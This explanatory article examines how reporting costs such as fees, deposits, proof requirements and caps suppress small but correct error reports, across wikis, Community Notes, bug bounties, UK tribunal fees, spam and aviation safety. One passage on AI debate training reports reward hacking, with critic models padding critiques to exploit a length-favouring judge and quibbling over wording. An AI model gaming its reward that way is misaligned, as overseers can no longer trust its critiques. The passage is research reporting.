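# Participation thresholds that silence small but correct corrections in oversight systems

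## What is a participation threshold, and what counts as a small correction?

A participation threshold is the point below which a person finds an error not worth the trouble of reporting. For example, a reader looks up her town's bridge on a wiki, a website whose readers can edit its pages. The article gives the opening year as 1957, but she walks past the bridge's plaque every morning and knows it was 1975. She clicks "edit", sees that she needs a username, a password and a confirmation e-mail, and closes the tab, leaving the wrong year in place.

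Hill, Champion, Shaw and colleagues (2019), in *Research:Value of IP Editing*, argued against requiring accounts to edit Wikipedia, partly because "even a very low barrier to entry can be enough" to deter people from fixing a typo or adding a missing detail. Adding a missing comma takes a few seconds, as Hill and Shaw (2020) point out in *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, so a minute of registration can take many times longer than the repair. Even logging in may be too much. Schnalke (2014), a Wikipedia reader with an account, wrote on a personal page that for small wording fixes "it's not worth to log in", and kept making them logged out, which Wikipedia allowed. Requiring accounts does have a purpose, since by some estimates unregistered editors account for as much as 97% of Wikipedia's vandalism.

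The reader at the bridge is a *reporter*, the person or AI that may point out an error. The wiki and the volunteers who run it are the *overseer*, the person, organisation or system that receives reports and acts on them. (On a wiki, a reporter can make the repair herself, but other editors still decide whether it stays.) Registration is a *participation cost*, meaning anything a reporter gives up or risks to file a report, whether money, effort, reputation, access or a penalty. Her report would have been a *small correction*, a true report of an error that does little harm on its own. The *lost signal* is all the correct reports that were not filed but would have been if the participation cost were lower.

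The threshold depends on the reporter and the effort required as much as on the error. An editor who is already logged in will fix a wrong year, because even a faint satisfaction at seeing it right outweighs five seconds of typing. A correction is small if the error it fixes does little harm, however many characters it changes. A misplaced decimal point in a drug dose is a single-character error, but it can kill someone, so correcting it isn't small. Small corrections still matter in bulk, since few people would trust an encyclopedia with a wrong year on every tenth page.

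### How reports become oversight

As on wikis, any overseer that cannot check everything itself relies on others to report errors, and must then deal with what they send. Some of it is *spam*, reports that people or programs file with little or no checking, most of them wrong. Some of it is *gaming*, reporting to win the reward without serving its purpose. Both add to *triage*, the work of reading, checking and ranking incoming reports.

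AI debate is the most artificial of these arrangements, since the reporter is itself a model. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used it to train a Google model on competition-style mathematics. The model both writes a solution and, as the *critic*, attacks it. The *judge* in a debate is a weaker model or a human. Here it was a smaller Google model, which read the exchange and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward, r, is the share of votes for the solution, and the critic receives 1 − r, so a six-to-two vote for the solution gives the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Exposing a real error lowers the solver's reward, which gives it an incentive to make fewer errors, and helps the judge catch mistakes it would have missed. Gaming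 starts quickly, though. In early runs without a length limit, critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long answers. With a limit, the trained critic still rarely conceded, and it began quibbling over the wording of questions, such as whether a number should be real or complex.

Crowd feedback replaces the single judge with many. On Community Notes, the fact-checking programme of the social network X, contributors write short notes on posts they find misleading, and other contributors rate the notes. Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* that the public sees a note only once enough raters with opposing viewpoints have called it helpful. X adopted this rule after raters had favoured notes from their own political side, but it has not ended organised voting. Columbia Journalism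 Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes one note that earned a "helpful" rating in about three hours. The account behind the post then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote the note down, and about a day later the note had lost its status.

The volume of notes is a separate worry for crowd-based systems. AI programs may write notes on X but may not rate them, and Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI* warns that a limited supply of human raters faces an unlimited supply of drafts. Each successful correction already takes many ratings, with R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reporting 908 for each one by a human and 304 for each one by an AI. On those figures, AI notes need fewer ratings per success, so the danger is how many of them there could be.

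Flagging requires less effort from the reporter. A user presses a button beside a post and picks a category, and moderators or software decide what happens next. Most moderation systems depend on this labour, according to *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024). But users can easily file such a quick report in anger, and a determined group can flag a post only because it dislikes the author. Crawford and Gillespie's *What Is a Flag For?* (2014) calls the interactions between users, flags and platforms "complex and highly strategic".

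European law now includes rules that make flagging harder and rules that make it easier. Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act (2022) requires platforms, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing notices from people who often file manifestly unfounded ones. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) reports a preliminary finding under the same act that Meta failed to give Facebook and Instagram users a simple way to report illegal content. *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, from the technology-law society SCL, describes "several unnecessary steps and additional demands on users". Meta has since made commitments to simplify the procedure, and the new standard is two clicks, according to the headline of Euronews' *Meta muss illegale Inhalte auf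 Facebook und Instagram in zwei Klicks* (2026).

In a bug bounty, a software company offers to pay outsiders who find security flaws, usually through a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd that takes in the reports, triages them and handles payment. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) explains that the company sets the prices and the platform sets most of the entry rules. Only the first valid report of a flaw earns money, which encourages people to file before checking. Payment also rises with *severity*, meaning how much harm an error does if it stays in place, which encourages them to exaggerate that harm. Where filing is free, people can profit by submitting hundreds of guesses in the hope that a few are valid, and AI tools have made this far easier.

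### Seven kinds of participation cost

Overseers have responded to spam and gaming mostly by making reports harder to submit. Their methods vary widely but fall into seven kinds.

| Kind of cost | Example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Fee: a payment that the reporter never gets back | A platform charges $5 for each report, right or wrong | Invented for illustration |
| Deposit: a payment that the overseer returns unless it judges the report invalid or abusive, depending on the rules | Cantina keeps the stake on spam and low-effort AI reports, and refunds it when it rejects a report made in good faith | Oyama and colleagues |
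| Required proof or effort | GitHub requires a working demonstration of each bug | Oyama and colleagues |
| Reputation or account requirement | Community Notes contributors must reach a rating score of 5 before they may write a note | Mohammadi and colleagues |
| Cap on length or number | Immunefi allows newly registered researchers one report every 24 hours until their first paid report | Oyama and colleagues |
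| Minimum severity | A prompt in debate training tells the critic to raise only "material flaws" | Kenton and colleagues |
| Penalty for being wrong | Platforms in the EU must suspend the handling of notices from people who often file manifestly unfounded ones | Article 23 |

A cap discourages small corrections because making one takes away the chance to say something else. A newcomer who may file one report a day will not use it on a misleading error message if they might find something better to report later that day. Word limits have the same effect. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the reward for going over, so a sentence on a minor slip leaves less room for the main objection.

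A minimum severity threshold is unusual because the overseer openly decides which errors are too small to hear about. With a fee or a login page, nobody chooses the cutoff. It depends on how much money or effort a correction takes to submit, and the overseer may not know where it is.

Oyama and colleagues represent all these burdens as a single number in their model of bug bounties, because each makes taking part harder. This simplification is reasonable, but they note that it hides differences between the burdens. A deposit is harder on a researcher without ordinary banking, and an identity check excludes people in some countries. Immunefi's cap applies only to newcomers, while deposits and proof requirements apply to veterans too. A contributor can also face several burdens at once. Before writing a first note on X, a contributor needs six months of activity, a verified phone number and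 a clean record, and then has to earn the rating score.

### Severity, confidence and the effort of proof

A small correction can be almost certainly right and still take a lot of effort to prove. Severity is a property of the error, while confidence is how sure the reporter is that the error exists. The effort of proof is the work needed to convince somebody else, and it depends on the overseer's standards as well as on the facts. The wrong year on the bridge page, which has two digits transposed, is a very minor error, and the reader is almost certain of it. Yet to satisfy an editor who has never visited the town, she might have to spend an hour photographing the plaque, uploading the picture and finding a newspaper report from 1975.

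A security case shows that someone can be confident of a problem and still have no acceptable way to prove it, though the stakes there were higher. GitGuardian, a firm that looks for leaked credentials, reported private keys that had leaked. According to Oyama and colleagues, triagers closed the reports as "informative", a label that acknowledges a report but pays nothing, because they wanted proof that someone could exploit the keys. There was little doubt about the leak, but producing that proof would have meant crossing into an actual attack.

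Proving a report takes effort from the people who check it as well as those who write it. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) cites a finding that claims are less likely to receive ratings when they take more effort to research, define and refute. A note can therefore stall because it is tedious to check, even if the falsehood it corrects is serious.

Real data tend to mix problems that people don't notice with problems they notice but don't report. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) estimates how long problems with New York's street trees go unreported. In Manhattan, the first report takes about 2 days for a hazardous tree in poor condition and about 111 days for a root, sewer or sidewalk problem with a lower risk score. Severity surely explains part of the gap, but city inspectors told the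 researchers that root problems are often underground and hard for residents to find. Some of the 111-day delay therefore comes from people not noticing the problem, and making reporting easier would not have shortened that part.

The distinction matters for choosing among the seven kinds of burden. A penalty for being wrong deters reporters who are unsure, so the reader at the bridge has little to fear from it, as long as the overseer judges her report correctly. A proof requirement makes reporting much harder for her. An overseer who requires elaborate evidence to discourage guesswork will turn away people who were not guessing.

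### Reports that nobody files

A correct report has no effect if the overseer rejects it or filters it out, or if the reporter never files it.

Rejected reports leave a record. Mohammadi and colleagues cite research finding that, of the posts for which contributors had proposed at least one Community Note, 91% never had a note reach "helpful" status. That is a very large loss if many of the notes were right, but outsiders can investigate it because X publishes the notes and the ratings. The Center for Countering Digital Hate did so for the 2024 US presidential election and reported that 74% of accurate notes never reached users. Anyone who disputes its judgement of which notes were accurate can check the notes themselves.

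The reader at the bridge left no record of her correction. A wiki might log that somebody opened the edit page and went away, but the log would not contain the year she meant to type or show whether she was right. This is why the Community Data Science Collective's *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, a summary of Hill and Shaw's work, describes the cost of account requirements as "usually hidden".

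*Precision* is the share of reports that are correct, and *recall* is the share of real errors that get reported. Suppose a wiki has 100 errors and its readers send in 50 reports, 40 of them correct and each about a different error. Precision is 80% and recall is 40%. The wiki then starts requiring an account to send reports, and reports fall to 22, of which 20 are correct. Precision rises to 91%, but recall halves to 20%. If nothing else changed, the account requirement has kept out 20 correct reports. The editors can calculate precision from their own queue and will see an improvement, but they can't calculate recall because nobody knows the total number of errors.

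Rejections can also discourage later corrections. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a study in which having a note published raised the retention of first-time contributors by 5%. Oyama and colleagues treat the chance of a wrongful rejection as another deterrent to participation, since a researcher who expects to be turned away has less reason to start. Some corrections may go unfiled because of earlier rejections, which the overseer could have counted.

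Cities face the same difficulty with broken pavements and fallen branches, because a neighbourhood with few reports may have few problems or few people who report them. Liu and colleagues partly solved this by using duplicate reports. The first report establishes that a problem exists, and the pace of later reports shows how readily people report it. If further reports arrive every ten days on average, and people report independently and at a steady rate, the first one probably took about ten days to arrive as well. The method needs problems that many people come across separately, such as potholes, so it is much less useful when only one passer-by knows that a year is wrong.

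## Why does a flat cost stop small true reports before large doubtful ones?

A short formula gives the participation threshold. Let p be the chance that the overseer accepts a report, and R the reward for an accepted one. Let D be the deposit, F the fee, and e the effort of filing, expressed in money. A reporter who cares only about her own gain files if

pR − (1 − p)D − F − e > 0

She receives R only if her report is accepted and loses D only if it is rejected, so each is weighted by its probability. She pays the fee and makes the effort whatever the outcome, so neither is weighted. Being right helps her by raising p, but a large enough R can make up for a very small p.

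### A $10 correction and a $5,000 guess

We can compare two invented reports to a software company that pays for bug reports. Report A is about an account page that shows the wrong time zone. Its author has checked, so p is 0.95, but the company pays only $10 for something this minor. Report B is a claim that an attacker could take over any account. Its author copied the claim from an AI tool without testing it, so p is 0.05, but the company pays $5,000 for a flaw that severe. We first assume that filing takes no effort.

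| What the company charges | Expected gain from A | Expected gain from B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +$9.50 | +$250.00 |
| A $25 fee | −$15.50 | +$225.00 |
| A $25 deposit | +$8.25 | +$226.25 |
| A $264 deposit | −$3.70 | −$0.80 |
| A deposit of 25% of the reward | +$9.38 | −$937.50 |
| The same deposit, plus $12 of effort | −$2.63 | −$949.50 |

The $25 fee is more than A could ever earn, but it is too small to deter B's author. A's author gives up at a fee of $9.50, while stopping B would take a fee of $250. A flat fee first stops the reports with the lowest expected payout, p times R, so it stops a true report with a small reward before a wild guess with a huge one.

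If the rewards reflect the harm, a one-in-twenty chance of learning about a $5,000 flaw is worth more than a certain $10 correction, and a company that spends $25 checking each report loses money on A. Discouraging A can therefore make economic sense when both reports cost that much to check, but they rarely cost the same. An engineer can confirm a wrong time zone in a minute and may need a day to rule out an account takeover, so a uniform fee overcharges A's author and undercharges B's.

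Stuart Schechter proposed a charge of this kind in 2002, as part of a design for a market in software flaws. *Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004) describes the design's reward as starting at a minimum and rising daily until somebody claims it. A minor defect, such as a fault in the user interface, earns a tenth of the reward. Testers may also have to pay a charge equal to the minimum reward, which is meant to discourage frivolous reports. In Ozment's example, the minimum is $100, the reward rises by $1 a day, and the finder of an early minor defect receives $11. The example omits the $100 charge, which would leave the finder $89 worse off even if she were certain the defect was real. Reporting a minor defect would break even only after the reward had gone unclaimed for 900 days. Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags (2016), in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*,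 thought such a charge would keep many hackers from reporting, and said this was why nobody had put it into practice.

A deposit works better than a fee because a reporter who is usually right usually gets it back. A $25 deposit costs A's reporter $1.25 on average and B's reporter $23.75. But B's expected reward is $250, so B's reporter still files. Stopping B takes a deposit of about $263, and A's reporter stops filing at $190.

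With slightly different numbers, a flat deposit can stop B before A. A reporter accepts a deposit as long as it is smaller than the reward times the odds of acceptance, or R × p/(1 − p). The odds are 19 to 1 for A and 1 to 19 for B, so A's are 361 times higher. But B's reward is 500 times larger, so a rising deposit stops A first. If A paid $14, or if its reporter were 97% sure, a $264 deposit would stop B and leave A just worth filing. Flat deposits can therefore stop doubtful reports before true ones where rewards are fairly similar or where small corrections are close to certain.

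In *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, Bram Cohen, creator of the file-sharing system BitTorrent, suggests a flat deposit of around $100. His company has spent a lot of engineering time on AI-written bug reports, and he is worried about reports with roughly a 1% chance of being right. For a $5,000 reward, such a report would earn $50 and forfeit $99 on average, so the deposit would stop it. A would still have an expected gain of $4.50, so it would still be submitted. But the deposit would not stop B, at 5%, or a 1% guess at any reward above $9,900, and the largest rewards attract the most speculation.

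### A flat charge in the employment tribunals

Between 2013 and 2017, workers in Britain had to pay a flat fee to bring a claim against an employer. The fee was £390 for simple claims and £1,200 for others, such as unfair dismissal, whatever sum was at stake. The government introduced the fees partly to deter claims without merit. By the time the UK Supreme Court struck them down in *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017), claims had fallen dramatically, and the fall was greater among claims for small sums and claims that did not seek money.

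These charges worked partly like deposits, since a winner could hope to recover them from the employer. But only half of those who won an award received all of it, and about a third received nothing, according to Employment Cases Update's report of the case (2017). If a third of winners collect nothing and the rest collect in full, a worker who is 90% sure of winning would have a 60% chance of seeing any money. If she were owed £200 and had to risk £390, her expected gain would be £120 and her expected loss £156, so she would not sue, even though her claim is very probably good. The court reasoned similarly that, where the sum is modest, a sensible person sues only if she is "virtually certain" to win, recover the fee and collect.

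The barristers Chris Bryden and Michael Salter point out in New Law Journal's *Employment fees* that the success rate barely moved after the charges, although claims fell by almost 80% by their estimate. This suggests that the charges did not mainly remove weak claims, but it is not a clean test, because success rates also depend on which cases employers choose to settle. The result fits the formula if claims differ much more in value than in strength, because a flat charge then selects mostly for value.

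### A deposit that grows with the reward

Suppose the company instead sets the deposit at a fixed share of the reward, D = kR. With no fee or effort, the reporter files if pR − (1 − p)kR is above zero. R now appears in both terms, so it cancels, and what remains is

p > k/(1 + k)

If the deposit is a quarter of the reward (k = 0.25), a reporter needs a 20% chance of acceptance to break even, whether the reward is $10 or $5,000. Reporter A deposits $2.50 and keeps almost all of her expected gain. Reporter B would have to deposit $1,250 and would lose $937.50 on average. The company could lower k to about 0.053 and still deter B, and A would then risk only 53 cents.

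A fee can also work this way if it grows with the reward. At F = kR the condition is p > k, so a 20% fee gives the same cutoff as a 25% deposit, although it takes $2 from A's author even when she is right. In ordinary British courts, fees for small claims were already related to the value of the claim, and the Supreme Court contrasted them with the tribunals' flat fees.

The company has to know R when the report arrives, but at that point it knows the severity only from the reporter's claim. If the deposit rises with the severity she claims, exaggerating makes her risk more money on a claim the company is less likely to accept. Understating the severity would reduce her deposit, so the company also has to cap the reward at the amount for the severity she claimed.

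So far p has been fixed, but a reporter can often raise it by checking. Laszka and colleagues modelled that choice for bug bounties. In one version, a hacker earns a bounty for each valid report, spends time, and loses a set amount for each invalid report, which is nearly the formula above. Without any penalty or limit, hackers do best by not checking at all, since checking takes time and they lose nothing by sending a wrong report.

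Suppose B's author could learn for $200 of work whether the flaw was real, and would then file only if it was. With no deposit, checking cuts her expected gain from $250 to $50, so she files without checking. With a $1,250 deposit at risk, she would expect to lose money by filing without checking but still gain $50 by checking, so she checks. A large enough deposit can thus replace a guess with either a sound report or no report. A flat deposit would have to exceed about $211 to have this effect, and a deposit that large would deter A's author from filing. In Laszka and colleagues' model, too, the penalty can deter hackers from taking part if bounties are very low.

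Required effort undoes much of this, because the company can return a deposit but not the time spent on a report. Suppose it requires a short recording of the bug, and making one takes A's author half an hour, which she values at $12. Her expected gain falls to −$2.63. Even without the deposit, she would expect to lose $2.50. To make reporting worthwhile for her, the company would have to raise A's reward to about $12.80 or require less work. If there were no deposit, $12 of effort would not deter B's author.

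### Postage and bonds for email

Much of this reasoning comes from research on spam email. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed making the sender's computer solve a puzzle for each message, an approach now known as proof of work. A puzzle might take ten seconds to solve and a hundredth of a second to check. It depends on the message, the time and the recipient, so a sender can't reuse one solution for a whole mailing list. Ten seconds hardly matters to somebody writing to a friend, but a million messages would keep one computer busy for almost four months. In the formula, this work is pure effort that nobody gets back. Because the puzzles would also burden honest bulk mail, such as a call for conference papers, Dwork and Naor let approved senders pay a fee to skip them and let recipients list correspondents whose mail they would accept without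 one.

Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated in two ways how hard the puzzle would have to be. To make spam unprofitable at the highest prices that spammers had charged, each puzzle would have to take about 43 seconds, which limits a computer to 2,000 messages a day. To keep spam down to 1% of email if spammers controlled a million hijacked computers, each puzzle would have to take 346 seconds, which limits a computer to 250 messages a day. Records from a large British internet provider showed that the stricter limit would get in the way of 13% of legitimate senders during their busy hours, and the looser one 5%. Even at 2,000 messages a day, spam would still be profitable for goods with very high margins, such as fake medicine that costs $2.50 to make and sells for $59.95. Like report B, that spam survives because the prize is large enough to cover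 the cost of many failures.

Later proposals tried to make spammers do more work than everyone else. Gardner-Stephen's *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* proposes requiring a puzzle only for mail that a filter has already flagged as suspicious. The work required then depends on a rough estimate of whether the message is any good, and most honest senders do none. Hijacked computers remain a problem for computational postage in general, as John Levine argued in *Another try at proof-of-work e-postage* (2006) on his blog, Internet and e-mail policy and practice.

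The closest precursor of the refundable deposit is the attention bond, which Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006) describe in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*. A recipient sets a sum that strangers must deposit to reach her, then reads each message and decides whether to keep the money or return it. The sender's expected cost is the bond multiplied by the chance that the recipient keeps it, so a long-lost friend expects to lose much less than a spammer. Senders know what they are sending, and the bond makes them act on that knowledge before the recipient reads anything.

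Loder and colleagues also analysed a flat tax on every message and found the problem that A and B illustrate. The tax drives out the senders who gain least from sending. This helps if they are also the least valuable to everybody else, but if the valuable senders gain less, the tax removes either them alone or everyone. "Screening can happen only if costs differ by sender type", they write. Their bond makes costs differ by letting the recipient decide whether to keep or return it, but she can't tell strangers apart in advance, so she has to set the same sum for all of them. A sender with enough to gain can still afford to lose the bond, as B's author can afford to lose a flat deposit.

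Loder and colleagues describe an experiment with email stamps that supports part of the theory. Senders who had to pay became more selective and sent fewer messages. But recipients did not treat the postage as a sign that a message was valuable. They had some reason not to, since paying for a stamp shows that the sender expects to benefit but gives little indication of whether the recipient will.

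### When the overseer gets it wrong

The p in the formula is the chance of acceptance, which is lower than the chance of being right if the overseer makes mistakes. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), a study of why bug bounty programmes reject reports, describes reviewing as largely manual and calls for more consistent judgments. Suppose A's author is 95% sure of her facts, but the company wrongly rejects one in four correct reports. Her chance of acceptance falls to 71%, and a flat $25 deposit is no longer worth risking for a $10 reward. With the 25% deposit, she would keep filing until the company wrongly rejected about four in five correct reports. The more confidence the company requires, the fewer wrongful rejections it takes to stop her. If it required 80% confidence, by setting the deposit at four times the reward, she would stop filing if it wrongly rejected one correct report in six.

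An overseer who keeps forfeited deposits also has a reason to reject good reports. Loder and colleagues suggest that a recipient may still return a bond to show interest in the sender, protect her reputation, compete with other recipients or avoid retaliatory charges later. These reasons are weaker for a company dealing with someone who sends one $10 correction and never returns. Giving the forfeited money to someone else would be safer. Loder and colleagues consider a charity or a government, and a reader of Cohen's post also suggested charity. Schechter's design has a trusted third party rank the reports and make sure that the company pays. Cohen also admits that swindlers could set up bounties for fake projects and keep the deposits.

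### Risk, money and false names

Most people dislike a small chance of a large loss, and the formula doesn't include this. With a flat deposit of $150, A is still worth $2 on average, but its author would have a one-in-twenty chance of losing $150 to earn $10. Many people would refuse, so she would probably stop reporting well before the deposit reaches $190.

A deposit that grows with the reward moves this risk to the severe reports. A researcher who is 90% sure of a $5,000 flaw would have to put down $1,250 at k = 0.25. Her expected gain is $4,375, but she has a one in ten chance of losing $1,250 over an honest mistake, and she may not have the money. Cohen would refund anyone who was at all earnest, which removes most of that risk but requires somebody to judge earnestness. Lowering k to 5.3% also helps, because she would put down only $265 and B would still not be worth filing.

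Even a small deposit is a lot of money for some people. Levine objects in *Attention Bonds* (Internet and e-mail policy and practice, 2008) that a two-dollar bond would take a large part of a week's spending money from someone at an internet café in Ghana or Nepal, who probably has no bank account to pay it from. A's $2.50 deposit would be no easier for that person to pay. Basing the deposit on the reward ignores the reporter's income. The British tribunals reduced or waived their charges for people with low incomes and little savings, but the Supreme Court still found that some households on low to middle incomes could pay only by giving up an acceptable standard of living.

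False names weaken deposits less than they weaken most other barriers. A banned spammer can come back under a new name, as Loder and colleagues point out, and can get round a limit on reports per account by opening more accounts. A deposit on every report costs the same under any name. But if the overseer makes an exception for beginners and lets them file their first report free, a spammer with a thousand accounts gets a thousand free guesses. Beginners, though, are also the people most likely to have a single small correction and no reason to pay to report it.

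### Reporters who act from goodwill

Sridhar and Ng concluded that security researchers are motivated mainly by things other than money. In an analysis cited by Oyama and colleagues, they used more than 3,800 months of data from HackerOne programmes and found that the supply of reports responds only weakly to the size of the bounty. The formula can include these other motives if R covers everything a reporter gains from acceptance, such as credit or the pleasure of seeing an error corrected. If A's author values that pleasure at $20, a $25 fee leaves her $3.50 ahead, so she files. If she values it at $10, she is $6 short and doesn't file. Some small corrections will therefore still be filed despite a flat fee, mostly by the keenest reporters.

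A proportional deposit is also weaker when reporters have other motives, because the overseer can scale it only to the reward it pays and doesn't know what else they stand to gain. On a wiki that pays nothing, a deposit of 25% of the reward is zero. This suits the reader who wants to correct the bridge's opening year, since her report would take only effort. But a group that flags posts because it dislikes their author would also pay no deposit, and its members may care far more about winning than she does about a date. A flat deposit might stop some of them, but she would also have to put down money to report that the bridge opened in 1975.

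## What does an overseer gain and lose by raising the cost of reporting?

An overseer who makes reporting harder has fewer reports to check but leaves more errors uncorrected. Suppose a software company receives 1,000 reports a month and spends $25 checking each one. Of these, 900 are spam, 90 are small corrections and 10 describe serious flaws. An unreported small error costs the company $40, and an unreported serious flaw costs $10,000. The company then requires a working demonstration of every bug, and the next month it receives 300 spam reports, 30 small corrections and 9 reports of serious flaws.

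The company saves $16,525 on checking. The 60 missing small corrections cost it $2,400 and the missing serious report costs it $10,000, so it ends up $4,125 ahead. If the rule had deterred two serious reports, the company would have lost $5,850. The small corrections have little effect on the result, although the rule removed two-thirds of them. If each correction is valued separately, losing them will usually seem acceptable in return for less spam. They are worth more if small errors combine into large ones, or if minor reports give warning of serious faults.

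The company can also give more attention to the reports that remain, which can matter more than the money. Air traffic controllers have a similar problem with conflict alerts, which go off when software predicts that two aircraft may come too close. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Jennifer Homendy (2026), who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), cites an estimate that 81–87% of these alerts are a nuisance and warns that so many may dull controllers' responses to the critical ones. The NTSB investigated the January 2025 collision of an army helicopter and an airliner near Washington's Reagan National Airport.

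In the half hour before that collision, the alert was audible behind 18 of the controller's transmissions. When it sounded for the two aircraft that collided, he took about six seconds to respond, partly because he was still talking to another helicopter, so the delay doesn't prove that false alarms had dulled his attention. The NTSB recommended alerts that show how severe each conflict is, so that controllers can pick out the urgent ones. An overseer with too many reports could likewise try sorting them better before making them harder to file.

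A higher cost also discourages gaming, since someone who sends a hundred exaggerated reports has to bear it a hundred times.

### When small errors add up

Small errors do the most damage when many steps depend on one another. If each of a calculation's 100 steps has an independent 1% chance of error, and any error makes the answer wrong, the answer has about a 37% chance of being right (0.99^100). Halving the error rate at every step raises that to 61%.

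An overseer who considers one step at a time will underestimate this gain. Making one of the 100 steps perfect raises the chance of a right answer from 36.6% to 37.0%, which seems too small a gain to justify a report. Making all 100 perfect raises it to 100%. That is a gain of 63 percentage points, much more than the 37 points from adding up a hundred gains of 0.37, because each repair raises the chance more when the other steps are sound.

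The arithmetic changes if the errors are not independent. If one faulty setting makes all 100 steps go wrong together 1% of the time, the answer is right 99% of the time. The arithmetic also doesn't apply to work whose parts don't depend on each other. An encyclopedia with 100 dates, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, has one wrong date on average, and the other 99 are still correct. Readers may trust the encyclopedia less, but the harm grows roughly in proportion to the number of errors.

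The value of a small correction also depends on whether the error repeats in the same direction. If a surveyor lays a tape measure end to end 100 times, with a random slip of about 1 mm each time, her total will typically be off by about 10 mm, since many of the slips cancel out. If the tape is 1 mm too short, those errors add up to 100 mm. A report that the tape is short is therefore worth much more than a report of one slip, although each error is about 1 mm.

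People can also get used to small departures from a rule. Helicopter crews near Reagan National were supposed to see an aircraft before asking to keep clear of it by sight. An army instructor told investigators that he sometimes answered before he had seen the aircraft, if he knew it was far away. Homendy explains that such gaps between rules and practice can widen if nothing bad happens, and the NTSB concluded that this kind of drift had made a collision more likely. Correcting an early departure would have prevented little harm that day but might have stopped the habit from spreading.

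### Do minor reports warn of serious faults?

Herbert Heinrich, who studied workplace accidents in the 1930s, derived a "safety triangle" from about 50,000 incidents, with 29 minor injuries and 300 events that hurt nobody for every major injury. Safety managers concluded that minor and major accidents have similar causes, so fixing the causes of minor ones prevents deaths. Many industries therefore collect reports of near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but didn't.

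The Washington collision, which killed 67 people, seems to support him. Between October 2021 and December 2024, the airport had 944,179 commercial flight operations and 15,214 close encounters between airliners and helicopters (Michigan Public, 2025). In 85 of them, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) concludes that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had data showing repeated close encounters but did not analyse the data sufficiently or act in time. Homendy told reporters that the data came from a voluntary safety reporting system that the FAA "could have used any time" (FlightGlobal).

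But one collision isn't enough to show how often such a record precedes a crash, because a busy airport may have many close encounters and never a collision. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Data Accessibility Study Index* describes a 1990 analysis that found that near midair collisions rose with airport traffic but had no statistically significant relationship with actual midair collisions. Another analysis, from 1988, found no relationship between airlines' incident rates and their accident rates.

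Barnett (1997) found that major US airlines with more nonfatal events had, if anything, a lower risk of passenger deaths between 1990 and early 1996. The correlation was −0.10 for incidents, the least serious events, and −0.34 for serious accidents, so leaving out minor events made nonfatal events a worse warning sign of deaths. He also noted that in US domestic operations between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, accidents and incidents per flight doubled while the risk of death per flight fell by a factor of three.

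These figures are strong evidence against ranking airlines by their number of minor events, but weaker evidence against reading the reports. Fatal crashes were so rare that an airline could be the safest of its group in one decade and in the bottom half in the next, and the FAA index warns against taking the correlations literally. A report that leads an airline to fix a fault also prevents the crash it warned of, so the most useful reports look like poor predictors.

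*Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) used a larger sample, 27,446 American mines followed from 2000 to 2012, to test whether events in one year predicted a death in the next. Mines that went on to have a death had reported 1.21 no-injury events per 200,000 working hours, compared with 0.18 at other mines. Each additional no-injury event was associated with 8% higher odds of a death the following year, or 2% higher after adjusting for hours worked and the number of injuries.

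With those adjustments, ordinary injuries no longer predicted deaths, but events that hurt nobody still did. The reporting rules may explain why. A mine has to report roof falls, explosions, long-burning fires and hoist failures even if everybody escapes, and any of these could have killed someone with worse luck. A small correction concerns an error that would do little harm even with worse luck, so the mining result doesn't apply to it directly. The wrong time zone on an account page would resemble a near miss only if the same fault could, for example, send out payments on the wrong day.

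In medicine the claim is still disputed. *Near Misses as Signals of System Vulnerability in Thoracic Surgery* (2026), a review of earlier research, argues that smaller failures, such as missed cues and delayed decisions, typically build up before a serious outcome. Woodier's doctoral thesis (2023) challenges the belief that learning from near misses makes patients safer, arguing that incidents in complex modern systems have many causes and can arise without apparent warning. Marriott's *Triangular Fallacy* goes further and argues that there are few if any causal links between minor and major accidents, so effort spent on minor ones distracts from the real dangers.

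Hospitals would struggle to settle the matter from their own records, because staff report so few near misses. *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting* (2026) surveyed 2,200 operating room nurses in China. In the previous year, 1,551 of them had seen at least one near miss, such as a miscount of sponges or needles, but only 478 of those (31%) had formally reported one. The share of near misses reported was probably even lower, because 79% of the 1,551 had seen more than one, and nurses counted as having reported even if they reported only one.

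Making reporting easier would not be enough if nobody acts on the reports. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, used US airline data from 1990 to 2007 and found that airlines improved after near misses whose danger was obvious, but not after those without clear warning signs. An overseer who receives a minor report may therefore miss the larger fault behind it. Overall, the evidence gives an overseer good reason to want reports of harmless events that could have been disasters, but much less reason to expect a typical small correction to serve as a warning. The value of such a correction depends mostly on whether errors accumulate.

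### The race to find a severe bug

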